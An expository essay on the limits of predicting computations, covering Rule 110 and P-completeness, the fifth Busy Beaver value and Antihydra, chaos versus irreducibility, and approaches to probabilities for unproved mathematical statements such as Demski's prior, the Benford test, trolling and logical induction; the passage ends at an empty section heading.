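Cook proved that Rule 110, though simple, can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Cook encoded the machine and its tape in a central pattern of cells and two patterns that repeat forever to the left and right. Rule 110 never stops, so the question corresponding to halting is whether a certain pattern ever appears. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) notes that this question is undecidable.

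Neary (2008) reports in *Small universal Turing machines* that when the cells on both sides are blank instead of filled with repeating patterns, a program can always determine whether one given row will lead to another. The difficulty therefore depends on the starting state as well as on the rule.

The state of one cell after t steps can always be computed. Only cells within a distance of t can affect it, so about t² updates are enough. With one processor for each cell, all the updates in a row can happen at once, but the computer still has to go through t rows. Could a cleverer use of many processors skip most of the rows?

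NC is the class of problems that parallel computing can speed up this much. With polynomially many processors, the number of steps needed to solve them grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Every problem in NC is also in P, the class of problems that a single processor can solve in polynomial time. Most experts think P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it.

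A problem in P is P-complete if a very simple procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. As Aaronson explains, the procedure has to be simple because a procedure allowed polynomial time could solve the original problem itself and pass on the answer. Every problem in P would then count as P-complete. One common definition therefore limits the procedure to about log n bits of working memory.

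Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. The earlier proof that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine used an intermediate system that encoded the tape at such length that the simulation was exponentially slow. Neary and Woods found a simulation that takes only polynomial time. So if parallel computers could predict Rule 110 exponentially faster than by computing each row in turn, they could do the same for every problem in P, and P would equal NC.

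This is good but conditional evidence against a huge shortcut, and it does not rule out smaller ones. For instance, a computer could prepare a table of what every short block of cells becomes ten steps later, and use it to advance ten steps at a time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding that one must simulate each step in sequence, "without shortcuts".

### Irreducible systems with predictable features

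The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its state after a million steps than to work through all million. He suggested that many natural systems are like this, and that this explains why complex systems are so hard to model. He is more cautious about particular systems. In a note on Wolfram Science, he writes that he strongly suspects irreducibility keeps the prediction of Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, out of NC, the class of problems that can be solved efficiently in parallel, but that nobody yet knows how to prove this.

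Even if Wolfram is right, people seldom need the complete state of a system. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for features of cellular automata that are easier to predict than the cells themselves. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a label that discards some of the detail, and tested whether the current labels alone determine the labels a few steps later. If they do, the labels form a simpler automaton, which one can run instead of the original.

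The cellular automaton Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and labelled a group 1 if all three cells held 1, and 0 otherwise. The labels follow Rule 128, under which a cell holds 1 only if it and both its neighbours held 1 a step earlier. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink from both ends. A stretch of 30 disappears after 15 steps whatever surrounds it, and we can know this without computing the rest of the pattern.

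They managed to simplify 240 of the 256 automata of this basic type. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they couldn't tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. They did simplify Rule 110, the only one of the 256 that they counted as proven irreducible. But the simpler automaton shows only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first row, a fact they call trivial. Their work shows that an irreducible system can still have some predictable features, but these may not be the features anyone wants to know about.

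### The longest-running small machines

Mathematicians use the Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, to study how small a program can be and still have behaviour that is hard to compute. The problem concerns Turing machines that start on a tape of 0s. Each machine has a few internal states and a table that lists, for each combination of state and symbol, which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With five states and two symbols, the table has only ten entries. Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts.

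If a program could compute S, it could decide whether these machines halt, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will run forever. Any computable upper bound on S would also work, so S eventually grows faster than every computable function. The first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

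Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe the proof of this value in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables for five states, but many differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never uses. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines to check. An online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic position, wrote programs that could each determine whether the machines in a large family halt. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys completed a version of the proof in Coq, software that checks every step of a formal proof.

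Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. A computer running 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine one step at a time.

The problem may be out of reach for six states. Even the former record-holder runs for more steps than a tower of powers (10 to the 10 to the 10, and so on) with eleven million tens in it. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reported 1,303 undecided machines on October 30, 2026. One of them, Antihydra, can be described in a few lines. It keeps a number that starts at 8 and a counter that starts at 0. If the number is even, the counter goes up by 2, and if it is odd, the counter goes down by 1. The number then grows by half, rounded down. The machine halts if the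 counter ever reaches −1.

| Number | Counter after this step |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 |
| 18 | 6 |
| 27 | 5 |
| 40 | 7 |
| 60 | 9 |
| 90 | 11 |

If odd and even numbers came up like the two sides of a coin, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, people have simulated 2<sup>38</sup> steps, and the counter has passed 2<sup>37</sup>. On the coin-tossing assumption, the chance that it ever falls back to −1 is below 1 in 10<sup>28,000,000,000</sup>. Hardly anyone expects Antihydra to halt, but a fixed rule generates the numbers, and nobody can prove that they will keep behaving like coin tosses. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can assign probability 1 to a machine halting even when it provably never halts.

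Slightly larger machines encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes, so it halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Another machine, with 748 states and fully specified by a table of 1,496 entries, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for nearly all of mathematics. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF can't prove that it never halts.

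### Proofs about particular programs

These results still allow people to know what a particular program will do. The theorems of Turing and Rice rule out a method that works for all programs. The time hierarchy theorem and P-completeness concern the worst case, so they leave room for a fast method that works on most inputs, or on the ones that matter.

Most of the programs that settled the five-state machines, for example, look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. In the same way, the squaring machine started from 3 never holds an even number, because the square of an odd number is odd. This argument covers every step of an endless run without computing any of them. Blanchard and colleagues report that one technique of this type was enough to settle over 99.87% of the machines that remained after they had set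 aside simple loops.

Programmers can also write programs that are easier to prove things about. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to the hardware), does what its formal specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. They had designed it with the proof in mind and avoided features of C that are hard to reason about. Rice's theorem did not rule this out, because they needed a proof for only one program, which they had written themselves.

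Klein and colleagues' proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code work correctly, and a specification can leave out something important. Proving that a kernel always obeys certain rules also doesn't tell us its state after a million steps, just as knowing that the squaring machine's number is odd doesn't tell us which odd number it is. For many purposes, people want to know whether the rules hold. But someone has to be able to state those rules precisely, and the design has to make a proof feasible. Antihydra's table of twelve entries, which people found by searching through machines rather than by designing one, is much harder to reason about than thousands of lines of code written with a proof in mind.

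### Chaos is a different problem

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small differences in the starting state grow until they dominate later behaviour. This difficulty comes from a lack of information about the starting state, which makes it different from irreducibility, though people sometimes treat the two as the same.

A system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part is chaotic, because any error in the starting value also doubles at each step. If one knows the start to ten decimal places, predictions are worthless after about 34 steps. But if the start is exactly 1/3, the trajectory alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and anyone can say where it will be after a million steps. By contrast, in the cellular automaton Rule 110, one can know every cell in the first row exactly and still have to do a great deal of work to find out what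 follows.

In the doubling example, each additional decimal place of measurement allows about three more steps of prediction, but more measurement doesn't help with Rule 110, because the starting row is already known exactly. Chaos magnifies empirical uncertainty, while the difficulty with Rule 110 is logical. A real system can have both problems and still be predictable in outline. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> molecules in the air of an office. The path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but a thermometer reading from a minute ago is a good guide to the temperature now.

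### Knowing how to find an answer

Aaronson argues that, for questions about knowledge, how long a computation takes matters more than whether it can be done, since almost every problem people want to solve is computable. Philosophers who discuss the limits of computation have usually concentrated on what computers can't do at all.

One of his examples is Gödel's 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. No program can determine whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof, but a program can determine whether it has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every possibility. With n = 1,000 there are about 2<sup>1000</sup> possibilities, far too many for a computer to try. Gödel asked whether there is a much faster way. This question is now called P versus NP, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P equals NP, a computer could find any proof of reasonable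 length in a reasonable time, and mathematicians would lose much of their logical uncertainty even though Turing's theorem would still hold. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

Speed also seems to affect what people call knowledge. When Aaronson wrote, the largest known prime was 2<sup>43112609</sup> − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that one" picks out exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually print its digits. Yet nobody would say that describing the number this way broke the record. Aaronson's explanation is that there is a fast way to get a number's digits from the expression 2<sup>k</sup> − 1, but no fast way is known to get them from "the first prime after 2<sup>k</sup> − 1".

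He suggests describing an agent's knowledge by the families of questions it can answer quickly. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to name the prime factors of 1,591, although both answers express the same fact. On his account, they know a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. The usual school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, while the number of steps in the best known factoring method for ordinary computers grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

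An agent limited to polynomial-time computation can draw every simple conclusion without becoming omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, and some ways of combining them. An agent who can perform these operations, and whatever can be built from them, can compute exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. So an agent can have every ability that follows simply from its other abilities and still be unable to play n × n chess perfectly.

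Aaronson himself points out several problems with this proposal. It doesn't describe how an agent with such abilities could learn a new algorithm. The same question can belong to both an easy family and a hard one. Deciding whether 432,150 is prime is hard if one treats it as a question about large numbers in general and trivial if one notices the final 0, so what an agent knows also depends on what it notices. A polynomial limit also can't show whether a single fixed task is feasible. Perfect chess on an ordinary board might take around 10<sup>60</sup> steps, which counts as a constant and therefore as efficient, although no player could ever do it. Aaronson replies that growth rates are usually a good guide in practice, but he also says that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions grow longer without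 end.

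## Is there a right probability for an unproved mathematical statement?

Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, but most mathematicians would bet that it is true. Theorists have tried to find out whether such a statement has one correct probability by listing the properties that good probabilities should have and checking whether any set of probabilities can have them all.

A computer should be able to calculate the probabilities, or at least approach them, and they should become coherent in the limit. If 30% of similar claims have turned out true and the reasoner knows nothing more, the next one should get about 30%. No sentence should get probability 0 or 1 without a refutation or a proof. The logician Haim Gaifman's condition requires that belief in a universal claim tend to 1 as the reasoner confirms each of its instances in turn.

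*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines probabilities as coherent if they obey the probability axioms relative to a theory such as Peano arithmetic, so every theorem gets probability 1. No program can calculate coherent probabilities for every sentence. They describe what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever, so the usual requirement is that the reasoner's probabilities on day n approach coherent ones as n grows.

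### Weights on completions

A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that includes all of PA's theorems and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Gaifman showed in 1964 that any coherent set of probabilities amounts to spreading a total weight of 1 over the completions. The probability of a sentence is the total weight on the completions that contain it. Theorems have probability 1 because every completion contains them. An independent sentence is in only some completions, so it can have any probability from 0 to 1.

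This leaves open where to put the weight. Gaifman's condition narrows the choice:

P(∀x φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) as n → ∞

A 748-state Turing machine searches for a contradiction in ZF and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, then for each number n, PA proves that the machine is still running after n steps. But PA can't refute the sentence "the machine eventually halts", so some completions of PA contain it. A probability assignment that gives those completions any weight violates the condition.

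In pure arithmetic, the only coherent probabilities that satisfy the condition in full give 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. PA settles every claim that a finite calculation can check, so if all such instances of a universal claim are true, they all have probability 1, and the condition then requires the universal claim to have probability 1 too. The same reasoning applies to claims with one more "for every" or "there is", and eventually to every sentence of arithmetic. No program can even approach these probabilities.

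The probabilities are less constrained if the language also describes something that arithmetic doesn't determine, such as an endless series of coin tosses. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proved in 2013, for a very expressive logic, that some probabilities satisfy Gaifman's condition without ruling out hypotheses in advance. For the coin, one could list every sentence that is true of some series of tosses, pick one such series for each sentence, and give the chosen series weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This proves that suitable probabilities exist, but it doesn't give a way to calculate them.

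### Drawing sentences from a hat

In 2012 Abram Demski proposed probabilities that a computer can approach. His procedure draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with the theory and the sentences already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is eventually kept.

Suppose the hat has only eight slips, all about even numbers that violate Goldbach's conjecture. Four say "there are no exceptions", two say "there are some exceptions", one says "there are finitely many exceptions, or none" and one says "there are infinitely many exceptions". Each slip goes back into the hat after it is drawn.

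| First slip drawn | Chance | Chance that "no exceptions" then gets in |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 4/8 | 1 |
| Some exceptions | 2/8 | 0 |
| Finitely many, or none | 1/8 | 2/3 |
| Infinitely many | 1/8 | 0 |

After "finitely many, or none", four slips for "no exceptions" and two for "some exceptions" could settle the conjecture, so the chance of "no exceptions" is 2/3. The conjecture therefore has probability 4/8 + (1/8 × 2/3) = 7/12. A similar calculation gives "finitely many, or none" a probability of 3/4, which is higher, as it should be, because the conjecture implies that statement.

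No program can always tell whether a sentence is consistent with PA, but a program can search for contradictions for longer each day, and its estimates converge. Every sentence that PA can't refute keeps a probability above zero, because it might be drawn from the hat first. But the 7/12 depends on how many slips of each kind are in the hat, which logic doesn't determine.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, also points out that if PA's axioms aren't built in from the start, Demski's method gives probability zero to all of them being true together, because it treats the infinitely many induction axioms independently. Garrabrant and colleagues changed the method to draw random programs that print lists of sentences. A single short program can print all of PA's axioms, so one draw can include them all.

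*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) starts from descriptions of possible worlds. Every sentence with a given depth of nested "for every" and "there is" is equivalent to a list of mutually exclusive descriptions. Some descriptions are contradictory, and no program can identify all the contradictory ones, so a reasoner could unknowingly assign probability to an impossible world. The number of descriptions grows faster than exponentially with the depth, so the method is impractical for complicated sentences.

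### A conflict between the requirements

Even a modest version of Gaifman's condition causes problems. Logicians call a sentence Π<sub>1</sub> if it states that every number passes a given test that a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture and "this program never halts" are examples. A Π<sub>2</sub> sentence states that for every number there is another such that the pair passes such a test. The claim that the Collatz rule always reaches 1 has this form, because it means that for every starting number there is a number of steps after which the rule reaches 1.

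A reasoner can become certain of every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence in the limit, for instance by becoming more confident that a program will never halt the longer it runs. But Will Sawin and Demski proved in July 2013 that if such a reasoner also meets some plausible coherence conditions, it will give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π<sub>2</sub> sentences, according to the abstract that MIRI published in December 2014.

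A self-referring sentence shows why. Suppose a program calculates probabilities every day, and they converge to coherent probabilities that give every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence probability 1. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence S stating that the program's probability for S is below 1% on infinitely many days. S is Π<sub>2</sub> because it means that for every day there is a later one when its probability is below 1%.

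If S were false, there would be a last day on which its probability was below 1%. "The probability of S is never below 1% after that day" would then be a true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, so the program would become certain of it. That sentence implies that S is false, so the probability of S would fall to 0, which contradicts the assumption that it stays at 1% or more. So S is true, which means its probability is below 1% on infinitely many days and can't converge to anything higher than 1%. If we replace "below 1%" with "below every positive fraction", the same argument gives a true sentence whose probability converges to 0.

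The program therefore can't approach coherent probabilities, satisfy Gaifman's condition for Π<sub>1</sub> sentences and avoid unearned certainty all at once. Demski's prior fails Gaifman's condition. The first sentence it draws might be "The 748-state machine eventually halts", so the probability of "it never halts" stays below 1 even though PA proves every instance. Gaifman's condition seems the better requirement to give up, because nobody will ever confirm infinitely many instances, and a little permanent doubt about whether ZF is consistent does less harm than near certainty that a true sentence is false.

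### The Benford test

Coherence in the limit is also too weak to be useful by itself, because we need sensible probabilities for claims about a computation before running it. *Inductive Coherence* points out that a program could assign arbitrary probabilities to such a claim until it had run the computation, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum standard that uses a family of huge numbers, 3↑ⁿ3. The rules are

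3↑¹k = 3ᵏ, 3↑ⁿ1 = 3, 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1))

so 3↑¹3 is 27 and 3↑²3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑³3, is a tower of powers containing more than seven trillion 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are all powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which means that the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1, this is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 start with 1. An algorithm passes the Benford test if it runs within a certain time limit and the probability it assigns to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

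A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the code, so the general version of the test covers every "irreducible pattern". This is a set of provable or refutable sentences, identifiable by a fast program, in which a proportion p are true and no fast program can do better by picking out a subset. In the first m sentences that a program of k bits picks out, the proportion of truths must stay within

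c × k × √(log log m) / √m

of p, for some constant c. Independent tosses of a biased coin would almost surely meet this bound. That the Benford sentences meet it is a conjecture.

The algorithm that passes the general test looks for the right class of similar sentences. To find a probability for sentence number N, it tries 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each candidate, it considers pairs of short programs, X and Y, that both accept N. X defines a class of similar sentences, and Y narrows that class to look for a subset where the candidate is wrong. The algorithm counts the remaining sentences it can already prove or refute, and compares the proportion that are true with the candidate, allowing for chance and for the length of the programs. It pairs each Y with the X that gives the candidate its best result, scores the candidate by the worst of these results, and chooses the candidate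 with the best score.

If X picks out exactly the irreducible pattern, no Y can produce much evidence against the correct probability, p. If Y picks out exactly that pattern, the evidence against any other probability eventually becomes overwhelming, whichever X is chosen in response. So the algorithm's answers must converge to p, but it is very slow because it has to simulate every program of up to log N bits.

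For the Benford sentences, 0.301 looks like the right probability, unlike the 7/12 for Goldbach's conjecture. A reasoner who gives a different answer is ignoring a frequency, and if the conjecture about the Benford sentences is right, no fast method could improve on 0.301. But the algorithm may never settle on a probability for an independent sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could pass the general test and also converge to coherent probabilities.

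### Respecting logical relations before finding a proof

*Inductive Coherence* concerns logical relations between sentences, such as when two claims about a program's output cannot both be true. A reasoner should respect these relations even before it can run the program.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Probabilities are inductively coherent if they satisfy three conditions:

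- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, the probability on day n of the nth sentence converges.
- If three such sequences provably have exactly one true sentence at each position, the three probabilities on day n for position n tend to a total of 1.

Because of the last condition, the probabilities of any quickly computable sequence of theorems tend to 1, even if the lengths of their shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the theorems form one of the condition's three sequences and the other two contain only contradictions. Then exactly one sentence at each position is true, and the contradictions' probabilities tend to 0, so the theorems' must tend to 1.

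For example, let the nth sentence be "the squaring machine, started from 3, holds an odd number after 10ⁿ steps". A program can write these sentences quickly, and they are all theorems. An inductively coherent reasoner must therefore become confident of the nth one by about day n, although 10ⁿ squarings would take far longer. However, "day n" means the nth round, and the calculations in one round may take exponential time or more. The version of Demski's method that draws programs satisfies all three conditions.

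### Why the two methods were hard to combine

In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* described learning frequencies and respecting logical relations as separate problems. Each had a solution, but neither solution seemed to help with the other problem.

Part of the difficulty is that Demski's hat can give a probability far from a known frequency. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the first ten million numbers have some property, and knows nothing else relevant about the number 7. It should be about 90% sure that 7 has the property. But "7 has it" and "7 doesn't have it" are short sentences, so one of them will usually come out of the hat before the long sentence about percentages. Both are compatible with the long sentence, so learning it hardly changes their relative chances. If the two short sentences have equal numbers of slips, the probability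 stays near one half.

Counting frequencies has the opposite weakness, because it can give equivalent sentences different probabilities. This can happen when the equivalence is hard to see and the sentences belong to different classes of similar sentences, each with its own frequency. "Logical Induction", published later in 2016, solved both problems together by treating probabilities as prices in a market.

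In 2016, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's work, published as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda*. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* objected that the algorithm takes double-exponential time and suspected that no program could determine how close an early estimate is to its final value. Another reviewer wanted natural examples where the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't. An adviser to Open Philanthropy noted that an inductively coherent system could still be certain of something unproved, as long as it corrected itself later.

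A companion paper on learning frequencies had more serious problems. One reviewer found errors in the proof of its main result but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares agreed that neither paper was very compelling alone and said that the interesting part was how badly the methods fitted together. In response to the complaint about speed, he said that earlier ideals of this kind were uncomputable, so double-exponential time was progress. That is reasonable for a theory of ideal reasoning, but it doesn't answer the objection that someone who has to act on today's estimate can't tell how good it is.

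### The trollable mathematician

A reasoner cannot avoid these complications just by starting with reasonable probabilities and updating them by Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that an adversary who reveals only true theorems can manipulate such a reasoner's beliefs almost at will.

Suppose P(φ) = 0.5 and P(ψ|φ) = 0.5. The reasoner gives 0.25 to φ and ψ both being true, 0.25 to φ being true and ψ false, and 0.5 to φ being false. A proof that φ implies ψ rules out the second case. The remaining cases total 0.75, so the new probability of φ is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and the odds on φ fall from 1:1 to 1:2. If the troll repeats this with other sentences in place of ψ, the probability falls to at most 1/5, then 1/9, and is below 0.1% after ten proofs.

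A proof can sometimes lead mathematicians to doubt its assumptions. For example, the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which states that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this implausible may become less confident of the axiom.

The troll can always find a suitable theorem. If ψ is a theorem of PA, PA also proves that φ implies ψ, so the troll only needs a theorem that the reasoner gives a probability of at most one half, assuming φ. Suppose there were none. Then P(ψ|φ) would be above one half for every provable ψ and for no refutable ψ, so a program that always halts could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by computing P(ψ|φ), which is impossible if PA is consistent.

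No program can separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. A program could apply any such method to a sentence about its own output and then do the opposite of what the method predicted.

The troll can raise the probability of φ by using the same trick on its negation, and can alternate between the two forever. If φ is provable, the swings end when somebody proves it, but until then the troll can make the probability as wrong as it likes. The trick works on any reasoner whose probabilities are computable, respect "and", "or" and "not", and never give a theorem probability 0. Demski, who credits the basic argument mainly to Garrabrant, also shows that updating on "φ is provable" instead of on φ doesn't solve the problem. He worries less about malicious trolls than about reasoners who mislead themselves by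 searching for proofs in an unlucky order.

One possible defence is to account for how the troll chooses which proofs to reveal. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches a result that blocks some defences of this sort. It points out that the troll doesn't need to halve the odds with each proof. A weaker troll that could only cut them by a tenth each time would need about seven proofs to halve them.

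### A prior that resists trolling

In January 2018, Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* described a solution by Sam Eisenstat. It uses the same hat as before, but a sentence now only has to be consistent with earlier draws under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check. Eisenstat also treats the order of the draws as the order in which the world reveals sentences. Each time somebody proves a theorem, the reasoner updates on the fact that this sentence was the next draw.

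Suppose that φ and its negation each make up 10% of the slips, ψ and its negation each make up 1%, and the rest are irrelevant. At first P(φ) is one half. After a proof that φ implies ψ, drawing "not ψ" before φ also rules out φ. Of every 22 relevant slips, 10 put φ in the collection at once, and the one for ψ leaves φ with an even chance. The new probability is 10.5/22, or about 0.48, compared with 1/3 under the ordinary update.

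More generally, if φ has a share μ(φ) of the slips, its probability can't fall below μ(φ) while φ remains undecided, because φ might always be drawn next. For the same reason, its probability can't rise above 1 − μ(not φ). In the example, the troll can never move the probability below 10% or above 90%. Eisenstat also proved that the probabilities converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. The limit depends on which sentences people eventually prove, but not on the order in which they prove them. If they eventually prove every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent. Since undecided sentences keep a nonzero probability, Sawin and Demski's result implies that the limit violates Gaifman's condition.

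This protection is weak for most sentences. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's drawn version, points out that the shares must add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a share above any given size. A troll can still move the probabilities of all the others from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and back. The reasoner also never learns how the revealed sentences are chosen. Even after a long run of theorems that count against φ, it expects the next sentence to be drawn from the same distribution.

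Logical induction doesn't update its market prices by Bayes' rule, but Demski still regarded it as the gold standard because it resists trolling and has many other desirable properties.

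## What does logical induction guarantee about a given program?

Logical induction, the method that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence, and a share pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. A separate program proves more theorems as the days go by, which settles more of the shares. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the day's prices. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited, where a gain or loss is possible if the proofs so far don't rule it out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if a program can compute its prices and no trader running in polynomial time can exploit them.

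Garrabrant and colleagues repeatedly use the same kind of argument to work out what this condition implies about programs. They suppose that the prices keep missing some pattern, then describe a polynomial-time trader that could exploit the mistake for unlimited profits at limited risk. Since no such trader can exist, the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

### Patterns that always hold

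The main example in "Logical Induction" is a slow program that returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove this for all inputs at once. For any single input n, there is a proof, which consists of running the program and checking its output. That proof may be enormously long, but the sentence "on input n the program returns 0, 1 or 2" is short, and another program can quickly write out such sentences for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

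Provability induction is the theorem that covers such lists. If a polynomial-time program can write the nth sentence on a list, and every sentence on the list is a theorem, the probability that the reasoner assigns to the nth sentence on day n tends to 1. If every sentence is refutable, that probability tends to 0. So from some point on, the reasoner is nearly sure by day n that the slow program's nth output is 0, 1 or 2, however long the run would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

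To see why the theorem holds, call day n the matching day for the nth sentence, and suppose the price on the matching day keeps dropping below 90 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. It never has more than $1 at risk, and it gains at least 10 cents each time, so its total profit grows without limit. The price can therefore be below 90 cents on only finitely many matching days, and the same is true for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

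This trader may have to wait a very long time to make much money. Suppose proofs of the first three sentences arrive on days 1, 10 and 100, and later proofs continue the pattern, each ten times as late as the one before. A share in the second sentence, bought on day 2, pays out on day 10. The trader then buys a share in the tenth sentence, which pays out on day 1,000,000,000. The share it buys next, in the billionth sentence, pays out on a day whose number has a billion digits, and by then the trader may have made only 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that cleverer traders could profit faster, but the example gives some idea of how long "eventually" can be.

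Pairing the nth sentence with the nth day is arbitrary. If a program can write the whole list quickly, a program can also quickly write only the sentences in square positions (the 1st, 4th, 9th and so on), so the reasoner must also learn to be confident of sentence n² by day n.

Under another theorem, if the output is known to be 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possibilities must add up to nearly 1 on the matching day. If an error in a helper program always means that the main program returns 0, the price of "it returns 0" must also end up at least about as high as the price of "the helper gives an error". The prices must satisfy these relations even before the reasoner can run either program.

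### Outputs that look random

When there is no usable pattern, the reasoner should fall back on frequencies. In the example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor gives a probability of about 10% to "the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7" if digits that late are hard to predict. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out the position in full even for n = 4. The example is usually given with the nth digit instead, which is wrong if taken literally. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader could know it by day n, and the price would have to approach 0 or 1.

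A list of provable or refutable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p, both in the whole list and in every infinite selection that a fast program can make from it, even using the market prices. For such a list, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that a bookmaker could otherwise keep making money by betting on one digit after another. If p were 0.1 and the price kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy at those moments. A tenth of its shares would pay $1, for an average gain of 2 cents each. To limit its risk, the trader would never hold more than one undecided share in total. Provability induction is the special case where the frequency is 1.

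If the slow program's outputs are pseudorandom and 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, a logical inductor will give each a probability of about one third. If a fast program can predict the 2s a little better than chance, the probabilities must reflect that. But we can usually only conjecture that a given list is pseudorandom. Yuan notes that nobody has even proved that pi is normal, meaning that every digit and block of digits appears as often as in a random sequence.

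Prices can also be reasonable individually but look badly calibrated as a group. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences arranged in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a cluster depends on whether the same remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence 50%. But each cluster, once complete, makes up more than 90% of the list so far, so either more than 90% of the sentences up to that point are true or fewer than 10% are.

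By the calibration theorem in "Logical Induction", among sentences assigned a probability near 80%, the proportion that are true tends to about 80% if it settles. If it doesn't settle, it is only guaranteed to keep returning to about 80%. The second case matters for predicting a single program because many of its outputs may depend on the same subroutine, and the predictions will then be right or wrong together.

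### Programs that may never halt

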